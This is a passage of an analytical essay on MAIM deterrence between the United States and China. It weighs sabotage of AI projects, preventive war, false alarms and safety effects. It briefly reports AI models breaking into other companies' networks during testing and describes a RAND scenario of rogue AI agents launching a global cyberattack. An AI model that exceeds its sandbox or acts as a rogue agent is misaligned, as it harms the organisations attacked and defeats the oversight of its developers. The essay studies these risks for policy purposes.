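Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would give states a reason to open their sites to each other. It is fair to say that any race carries this risk, but a policy of sabotaging on suspicion makes every mistaken suspicion more harmful. MIRI finds the claim about openness circular, because a government needs transparency to know when to carry out its threat, and it is supposed to get transparency by making the threat. Espionage could solve this problem if it were good enough for the early, less dangerous responses, which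 require less certainty than a missile strike.

A government that can't clearly see what a rival is doing could make one of two mistakes. It might learn of a breakthrough only from a press release, as the US government did with R1, or it might sabotage something harmless. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling chips, mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence, and attacking what turns out to be a national cloud-computing service.

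### Agreeing on what triggers a response

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at the point where thousands of AI systems carry out fully automated AI research. But AI takes over research gradually. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, warns of salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A company could also keep a few people to approve experiments so that it could deny its research was fully automated.

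Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of a recursion, creates a different problem, because dangerous abilities are hard to separate from ordinary product development. MIRI points out that frontier models improve at all kinds of tasks at once, so a better programming assistant is probably also a better AI researcher. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often add abilities after the main training has ended.

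Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also rely on inexact words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague, but they expect governments to clarify their limits by talking. If talking fails, they argue, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

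The power grid is an easier case for deterrence than AI research, because everyone would notice a national blackout. A rival can learn from sabotage only if it recognizes the damage as deliberate. Covert tampering is meant to look like bad luck, so the victim may fix its software and carry on. Such tampering could stop a project without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but the victim wouldn't learn which activities had provoked it. To make that clear, a government would have to use an attack the victim could recognize, which carries a greater risk of war.

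Diplomats would probably be the first to see this condition fail. One government would protest that another had crossed a line, the second would answer that it had never accepted the line, and work would continue. An eventual attack would then surprise the victim, and the threat of it would have deterred nothing. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders could see a breach more easily, but governments would give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI.

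### Acting in time

Once a recursion starts, a government has to notice it, decide what to do and get an attack ready:

time to spare = length of recursion − (detection + decision + preparation)

If these steps took two months, one month and one month, a year-long recursion would leave eight months to spare. A three-week recursion would be over before anyone outside noticed it. Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion would be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which they consider plenty of time. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so these are forecasts, and a government would have to choose its policy before knowing which was right.

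Preparation is the part of the total response time that a government can shorten in advance. Stuxnet took years to prepare, so an attacker that started work only when it detected a recursion would probably be too late for anything comparable. The attacker would need to gain hidden access to the rival's systems beforehand and keep renewing it. Hendrycks and Khoja regard this as routine work that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to do.

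Mazarr doubts that there will be one decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks its scientific and industrial results will take years to turn into power. A slow transition would give governments more time but less reason to attack. Delaney makes a similar point about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. China may not notice very fast progress until it is too late, while the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is too slow. Delaney therefore thinks MAIM fits best if progress takes months or a few years.

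Governments that expected to have too little time would probably prepare differently. Leaders might authorize attacks in advance, let commanders decide, or act on weaker evidence. Arnold describes how each side could come to believe that the other will strike early, and so decide to strike earlier still. Standing orders to sabotage a rival's data centers would therefore be a warning sign, even if nobody had yet carried them out.

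### Gaining enough delay

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a determined rival. Developers can restart a damaged run from a checkpoint, and an attack on hardware would have to reach many sites with different equipment. He has taken part in war games in which players act as the American and Chinese governments during a race to superintelligence. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking, or even missile strikes, halted AI development. Such games reflect what their designers and players already believe, so they are only weak evidence of how real states would behave.

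The delays estimated earlier support the same conclusion. If each hidden attack delayed the victim by 40 days, an attacker would need five successful attacks to gain six months, and the victim would learn something from each attack it discovered.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a related objection. The threatened loss is the AI project, but a state that gives in to the threat also loses the project, so it may as well try. A rough calculation makes the point clearer. Let V be the value a government places on winning, I what it invests in the attempt, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. On average, trying pays off when

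(1 − s) × V > I

If winning is worth ten times the investment, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to make racing a bad bet, and more than 99 percent of the time if winning is worth a hundred times the investment. Governments that see superintelligence as a matter of survival would value winning at least that highly, and no known form of sabotage is that reliable.

The attacker could add a punishment unrelated to AI, such as strikes on other targets. Suppose the punishment is as bad for the rival as winning would be good, and falls only on a state that tries and fails, since a winner might be powerful enough to prevent it. If winning is worth ten times the investment, sabotage has to work only 45 percent of the time to cancel the average gain from racing. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from disabling projects toward threatening the rival's country as a whole,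 which is much more dangerous. MIRI also notes that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that looks good on average if they were likely to lose a huge investment or start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if those attracted less sabotage. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. They also doubt that any state facing such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

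This is a good argument that sabotage would slow a race, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that MAIM would deter one. If the threat failed to deter a race, the outcome would probably resemble Abecassis's war games. Both sides would keep training while losing days or weeks to sabotage, and each would face pressure to escalate.

### Being believed

The rival also has to expect the attacker to carry out the threat. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM probably doesn't require hitting that many, because an attacker can stop one project without destroying a whole industry. But a developer with spare chips at a second site could resume within about a week, so hitting one target would rarely be enough.

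Even an attacker that could reach the right targets might hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague deterrents work. But if that threat works, it should also discourage China from attacking the power supply of an American data center. Missiles would be riskier still. According to Delaney, China apparently can't fire a long-range missile at the United States in a way that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear, so Washington might mistake a strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war.

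The risk a state would accept depends on what it fears. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a rival with very advanced AI could not safely attack a nuclear power. The rival could never rehearse a strike on all of the defender's nuclear weapons, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its control systems off any network. If the rival built a nearly perfect missile shield, the defender could turn to smuggled bombs or underwater drones. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed government that fell behind in AI would still be protected by its weapons and would have less reason to risk war over a training run. Mueller, writing in the same collection, cautions that a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack even if its fear were mistaken.

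Hendrycks and Khoja say that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defense. They expect opinion to shift toward this view, since the idea of mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also expect each step of escalation to make the threat of the next more believable. Opinion may well change, but the threat has to be believable when a recursion starts, and by then there may not be time for several steps.

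China doesn't yet seem to think in these terms. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't expect a sudden and decisive disadvantage, but a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might even prefer to let American companies go first, then steal or copy what they learn and put it to better use, a plan that sabotage would disrupt. These are Western analysts' interpretations rather than statements of Chinese policy, but they fit CNAS's finding that AGI is less central in Beijing than in Silicon Valley. If they are accurate, China has little reason at present to make the threat that MAIM requires of it.

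Delaney has put odds on the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

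0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These estimates, which are one analyst's guesses, give MAIM about a one in four chance of working. They also give a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China seriously delays American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome is about two-thirds as likely as MAIM working.

If nobody believed a threat of sabotage, governments would go on building AI as before, which is roughly what they are doing now. MIRI asks why states have not already begun to threaten each other's AI projects if MAIM is the default. Iran's threat against the Abu Dhabi campus is not an example of MAIM, because Iran was responding to American bombing plans and not to a bid for AI dominance. Supporters of MAIM can answer that nobody has yet made such a bid, so the claim that MAIM is the default remains untested.

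### Whether to fortify data centers

Critics and supporters of MAIM give opposite advice about whether to protect AI facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival as openly hostile if it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend AI facilities so that nobody could gain from attacking them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the American AI industry to be able to keep working after an attack.

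The two camps appeal to different parts of Cold War history. Strategists of the time generally held that protecting missiles made war less likely, because an enemy gained little by attacking weapons that would survive. They considered protecting cities more dangerous, because a state whose people were safe might think it could attack first and survive the retaliation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was mainly about keeping cities exposed. Mazarr likens data centers to the missiles, while Hendrycks and colleagues liken a superintelligence project to a missile shield over cities, since it could free its owner from fear of everyone else.

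Either comparison can fit, depending on what the data center is doing. A site that serves banks and military logistics resembles the missiles, and protecting it threatens nobody, but one in the middle of a recursion resembles a shield under construction. The same chips can do both jobs, so a rival would find it hard to tell which one a fortified building was for. Fortification is also poor evidence of hostile intent now that Iranian drones have struck Amazon's data centers, because any company could cite that attack as a reason to protect its own.

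Partial protection may be worse than either full protection or none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Developers could easily create this situation unintentionally, because better cybersecurity costs much less than burying a data center and they want it anyway to keep out thieves.

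According to Delaney, avoiding this would mean that those who favor MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, the one meant to resist the most capable states, so that rivals can still look inside and cause damage without resorting to missiles. Companies would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while leaving a way in for the Chinese government. This distinction was plausible when only major powers had teams of expert hackers, but it becomes harder to maintain when an AI system can break into a hardened test network for $168.

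Mueller also sees political and physical obstacles. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure, and much of it has backups elsewhere. To make it reliably vulnerable, the US government would have to persuade or compel those companies to leave some of their most valuable property open to foreign attack.

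## When a state would attack rather than wait

A government that threatens sabotage to deter a rival, as under MAIM, hopes never to carry out the threat. But a government might also attack simply because it expects to be weaker later, which political scientists call a preventive attack. A preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is about to begin. A training run harms nobody on the day it starts, so an attack on one would almost always be preventive.

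### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so rational governments should nearly always prefer some bargain to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state whose power is growing can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong, nobody can hold it to the promise. Knowing this, its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to the same cause, a shift in power so large and fast that no concession today can make up for it.

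Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points this year and another 100 over all later years. The winner of a war now would get all 200 points, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. The declining state would have a 60 percent chance of winning today, but only a 10 percent chance next year.

fight now: 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110

wait: at most 100 + (0.1 × 100 − 10) = 100

The second line assumes that the rising state hands over everything this year, the most it can offer. Next year it will concede only what the declining state could gain by fighting then, which is nothing. The declining state therefore attacks, even though a lasting 60–40 split would give it 120 points and the rising state 80, and war gives them only 110 and 70. If the declining state's chance of winning next year were 30 percent, waiting could give it up to 120 points, and the two sides could find a peaceful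 bargain.

Superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it would be an extreme case of such a shift. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the risks that would remain even if developers could make AGI reliably do what they wanted. Rivals might even find a controllable AGI more alarming, since its owner could use it against them. The commitment problem is much milder if AGI increases a state's power only slowly, as CNAS expects, because each year's shift would be small enough to bargain over.

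### Weighing an attack

A government does better to attack than to do nothing when

chance of success × value of the delay > direct cost + chance of escalation × cost of escalation

The direct harm to the attacker includes spent weapons, exposed agents and lost access to the rival's networks. The value of the delay depends on how likely the attacker thinks the rival is to gain lasting dominance if nobody interferes. The figures below are invented for illustration, on a scale where a major war is a loss of 1,000 points.

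| | Hidden sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 50% |
| Value of the delay, if the rival would otherwise win | 200 | 800 |
| Direct cost | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of a major war | 1% | 20% |
| Total expected cost | 12 | 210 |
| Attack pays if belief in the rival's dominance exceeds | 20% | 52.5% |

Suppose a government puts the chance of the rival's dominance at 10 percent. A missile strike would gain it 0.5 × 0.1 × 800 = 40 points against an expected loss of 210, and even hidden sabotage would lose more than it gained. Then its leaders read an intelligence report and raise their estimate to 60 percent. The strike now gains 240 points against the same expected loss, so attacking looks better than waiting, although nothing about the rival's project has changed. But if the leaders put the chance of a major war at 25 percent instead of 20, the strike's expected loss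 would again exceed its gain.

Sabotage becomes attractive at a much lower level of certainty about the threat than a missile strike does. A government that is worried but unsure would therefore probably try sabotage first, and the victim might respond before anyone had decided to go to war.

The rule compares attacking only with doing nothing. A government could also negotiate, speed up its own program or steal the rival's model, and an attack has to look better than those options too. Theft is an especially strong alternative for a country only months behind, since a stolen model would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

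Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project, each of which changes a different part of the rule. Protecting or hiding the project lowers the attacker's chance of success. Threatening retaliation raises the harm the attacker expects from escalation, though such a threat is hard to make credible if the attack would be limited or deniable. Reassurance, for instance through transparency or shared technology, makes the rival's success look less dangerous and so lowers the value of delaying it.

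### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers whether a country that is behind would attack the leader, which is the question most people ask. It also considers whether a country that already has AGI would attack to stay the only one. The paper assumes that rapid progress toward AGI continues and examines the politics of AGI rather than the technology. It develops a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, applies it to AGI, and works through three scenarios of how that pressure could lead to fighting.

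The study found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that war to preserve a monopoly on AGI seems more likely than war to prevent one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general, which would include strikes short of war.

The decision rule suggests why a country with a monopoly on AGI might be more tempted to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. It would know from experience what AGI can do, so it would be surer of what it stood to lose. AGI might also give it better means of attack and better defenses against retaliation. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast, and might risk a war over a technology that then disappointed. Since American companies lead, the finding is at least as much a warning about a possible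 American attack as about a Chinese one.

Nuclear history supports the low overall estimate but gives mixed evidence on whether states attack to keep a monopoly. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) documents how American officials in the early 1960s studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes. China tested its first weapon in 1964 without American interference. Israel, widely believed to have the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East, did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Like Iran, neither country had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

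*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two further reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to fight a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Nuclear deterrence is more durable than disbelief, which could disappear within weeks if a model did something spectacular.

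This dependence on belief creates a dilemma for people who brief governments. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the RAND study that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world might therefore make an attack more likely, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Clark doesn't treat the case for informing them as conclusive. But leaders who know little about AI are easier to frighten with a bad report, so keeping them uninformed is a poor way to prevent an attack.

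*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish repost of a RAND abstract, notes that uncertainty could make pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

One proposal is to change what a rival believes about the leader's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if it had AI that would let it easily overpower them. The commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe, but *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that it might work without being fully convincing, because it only has to keep an adversary's belief in the threat below the level at which the adversary would go to war. In the illustrative case, lowering that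 belief from 60 to 50 percent would be enough to rule out a missile strike, though not hidden sabotage.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is, and *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how sudden and complete the advantage would be. The nuclear cases can't settle that, because nuclear weapons never gave any country the lasting dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from superintelligence.

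### Why both sides might choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies the same pressures using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. It models the United States and China as two players. The simplest version is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither acted selfishly. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* earlier applied the same kind of game to the decision whether to accelerate work on AGI.

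In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both players choose sabotage. The invented payoffs below show how that happens, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 points by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better by one point in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both end up with 2 instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

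Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation in other games by letting players punish cheating. A likely explanation is that the threat of punishment in the next round does little to deter cheating if winning this round could make one player too strong to punish.

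Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and fall on both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or the spread of AGI to others. Using the invented payoffs, suppose each player's sabotage adds a risk that lowers both players' payoffs by 1.5 points. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now brings 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If the rival sabotages, joining in brings −1, while holding back brings −0.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the rival does, and this holds whenever each player's sabotage lowers both payoffs by more than one point.

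Such models can't show how likely sabotage is, since their results follow from the payoffs the modeler chooses. If engineers can restart a damaged run within days, or if sabotage might lead to nuclear war, governments may gain nothing from sabotage and the dilemma disappears. The models are more useful for showing how large a shared danger governments would have to see before cooperating became their better option.

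### How participants chose in RAND's exercises

RAND has watched people make such choices in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior American officials advising the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. At the start, participants learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American AI company asked for government support, saying its system had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI.

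Participants disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a significant advantage, and their views on this affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China or speed up the United States, while those who emphasized safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Root's models predict roughly this pattern.

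Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is worrying because officials are most likely to discover that a report is wrong when they follow those procedures. Participants had to judge the technical claims of both the Chinese program and the American company, and wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

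Six runs are too few to estimate how often a real government would attack. People in an exercise also don't face the consequences of the war they recommend, and these exercises simulated only the American side. The exercises are better evidence of how officials might reason than of what they would decide.

### What CNAS recommended

*Superpowers and AGI*, which the Washington think tank CNAS published on August 27, 2026, follows the competition between the United States and China through four phases, in which both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. None of its nine recommendations calls for a military strike, though news outlets covering the study in September reported that CNAS wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centers. One recommendation is to run a scenario exercise testing when and how the United States might intervene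 to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The study does discuss strikes as an option, however. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes its observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The study also suggests that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French article on Developpez.com, the study calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

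Jacob Stokes, its author and a former national security official in the Obama administration, went somewhat further at an online event on September 3. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language article published in Canada. He was asking agencies to prepare for a decision to strike, which goes beyond a discussion exercise but falls well short of recommending a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told reporters that attacking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless.

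Headlines dropped most of these distinctions. Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that instruction to a former Obama official. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was closer to the study, since Stokes did want the government to consider strikes. The simplified version also entered the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, where an AI-generated entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), recorded the study as suggesting strikes.

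The reaction in China gives some idea of how an attack might escalate. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would answer an attack on its data centers with missiles against the American mainland, the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu no longer speaks for any official body, and he risks little by making a threat in public. Even so, American planners could hardly assume that China would respond only in Asia. Chinese officials who knew the study only from headlines might overestimate how close Washington was to attacking.

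### False alarms

A government can follow the decision rule correctly and still start a war over something that isn't happening. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear program. After invading, they found no such stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

AI has since created a new source of such errors. Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that during the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyze the ship's cargo list, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot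 'almost started a war'* (2026).

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that the US military quickly prepared to intercept the Chinese ship by force. Officials discovered the mistake only shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026). The account rests on CNN's unnamed sources, and intercepting one ship would not necessarily have led to war. But a single analyst's use of a chatbot was enough to start preparations for an operation against a nuclear power.

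A similar mistake about AI training would be harder to catch. Sailors can board a ship and look at its cargo, but it is hard to tell from outside what a data center is being used for. Most large data centers do ordinary work, so false alarms are common even if intelligence agencies are good at their jobs.

Suppose agencies watch 100 large foreign sites, and two of them are secretly pursuing superintelligence. The agencies correctly flag 90 percent of the dangerous sites and wrongly flag only 5 percent of the others. On average they will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones:

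1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4.9) ≈ 27 percent

Nearly three out of four alarms would be false. By the earlier table's figures, an alarm this unreliable would still justify hidden sabotage if the leaders thought that any real bid would succeed, but it would fall far short of justifying a missile strike. A second, independent source could considerably raise the odds that the alarm is real, but two reports based on the same chatbot's output would count as only one.

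### Attacks that no government ordered

A state could also mistake an accident for an attack on itself. Biddle notes that in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during testing. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

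The known victims were companies, and the developers eventually explained what had happened. But if the same kind of accident led an American model to break into a Chinese AI company during a political crisis, investigators in China would find an unusually capable intruder operating from American computers. They would have little reason to believe an American company that called it a testing error, since a government caught spying might offer the same excuse. A log of the model's instructions could support the company's account, but sharing it would reveal how the company tests its models.

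Another RAND exercise tested how much the attacker's identity matters. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carried out a worldwide cyberattack. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For example, Washington might want to retaliate if China were responsible, but might need China's help to contain a rogue AI. Acting on a wrong first guess could therefore make the right response impossible.

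Many participants thought existing capabilities would be inadequate for such an attack. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. A direct line between the two governments would also help, but a rival would still have to decide whether to believe what it heard.

Accidental break-ins also give saboteurs a better excuse. A state that wanted to damage a rival's training run could use an AI system to do it and, if caught, blame a test that had gone wrong. This excuse would reduce the harm the attacker expects from escalation, and victims would be less willing to accept the explanation when it was true.

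### Forecasts and the pressure to act

Miles Brundage forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI would be able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do on computers, and forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 have since become common. States that expect AGI soon are under more pressure to attack, even if they think it no more dangerous than before, because waiting for better intelligence becomes riskier.

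A government that receives an alarming report may need three months to check it. Suppose it believes that a rival has an even chance of reaching AGI within a year, and that the chance each month stays the same until the rival succeeds. On that estimate, there is a 16 percent chance that the rival will reach AGI before the check is complete. If the government instead expects an even chance within ten years, the risk during those three months is less than 2 percent. It is easy to insist on a second source when the risk is that low, but the one-year estimate gives impatient officials an argument for acting on the first.

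Most forecasts of early AGI concern the leading American companies, so this pressure would affect the two governments differently. If China's leaders believed the forecasts, which many Chinese experts don't, they would have to decide whether to interfere before an American breakthrough. The United States would soon have to decide whether to defend a monopoly, the situation Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely of the two to lead to an attack.

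A short timeline also limits what an attacker can do. A government that has not already gained hidden access to a rival's systems might believe it can only launch a crude attack or wait. Repeated failed predictions would weaken the pressure to attack, but a government that had ignored several false deadlines might also dismiss a correct one.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would give both sides more consistent expectations. Brundage considers the speed dangerous. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which competition tends to reduce. Without it, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave governments less time to discover that an alarm was false.

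## What interference would do to the safety of AI development

Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to make AI development safer by slowing it down. But interference also affects who is ahead, how much developers rush and conceal their work, and whether they can trust their own models. Any of these changes could raise or lower the risk of accidents (unintended harm by an AI system), misuse (deliberate harm by someone using one), and loss of control.

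A threat that nobody carries out affects these risks differently from an actual attack. The table gives the likely direction of each effect and what supports it.

| Effect | Standing threat | Actual attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Safer, while the threat holds | Safer if it slows all sides | Argument |
| Smaller lead | Little change if all sides slow equally | Less safe if the leader would have used its lead for caution | Argument, a formal model, one company's own account |
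| Haste | Slightly less safe | Less safe | One experiment with volunteers |
| Tampering | No change, unless preparations go wrong | Less safe | Experiments on small models |
| Secrecy | Less safe | Less safe | Argument, a formal model |
| Better security | Safer | Safer for later models | Argument, a few accidents |

### Slowing every project

Safety researchers need time with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. *Against racing to AGI* explains why, using a simple framework borrowed from philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built, and a safety range, the most capable AI it could handle safely. Danger begins when the frontier passes the safety range. If racing doubled the speed of AI progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation, so developers would reach every level of capability with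 less safety work done. Slowing every developer equally would have the opposite effect.

Supporters of racing object that safety research needs capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so delaying AI also delays the work that would make it safe. This objection has become weaker as models have improved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models that existed then. He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is a judgment, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety work removes.

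Amodei also has in mind a delay that developers plan together. Sabotage comes without warning, and engineers who could have been testing a model have to look for the fault instead. If the attack destroys chips, safety researchers lose them too. A month of forced delay is therefore probably worth less than a month of planned delay, although researchers at other organizations can still use the time.

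Halting a training run doesn't remove the danger from AI models that already exist. In the mathematical model of an AI race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, so the risk continues during a pause until safety work catches up.

### Slowing only the leader

An attack on the leader alone delays the first dangerous model, but it also shrinks the lead that the leader might have used to take precautions. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei suggested that if the United States had a two-year lead over China, it could perhaps use six months of it to make its systems safe.

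Suppose the leading country would be ready to build a dangerously capable model in month 12 and its rival in month 21, but attacks delay the leader by six months. By the earlier estimates, a delay that long would take either several successful hidden attacks or the destruction of chips that the developer couldn't quickly replace.

| | No attack | Leader delayed | Both delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader ready | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
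| Rival ready | Month 21 | Month 21 | Month 27 |
| Lead | 9 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Caution, at a quarter of the lead | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |

The attack on the leader adds six months of forced delay and removes a month and a half of planned caution. It therefore makes the outcome less safe only if a month of planned caution is worth more than four months of forced delay. For any share of the lead that the leader would spend on caution, the break-even point is

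months of forced delay worth one month of caution = 1 ÷ share spent on caution

An attack on the leader does harm if the leader would have spent its whole lead on caution and planned caution improves safety even slightly more than forced delay does. The attack takes away no caution if the leader would have spent none of its lead that way.

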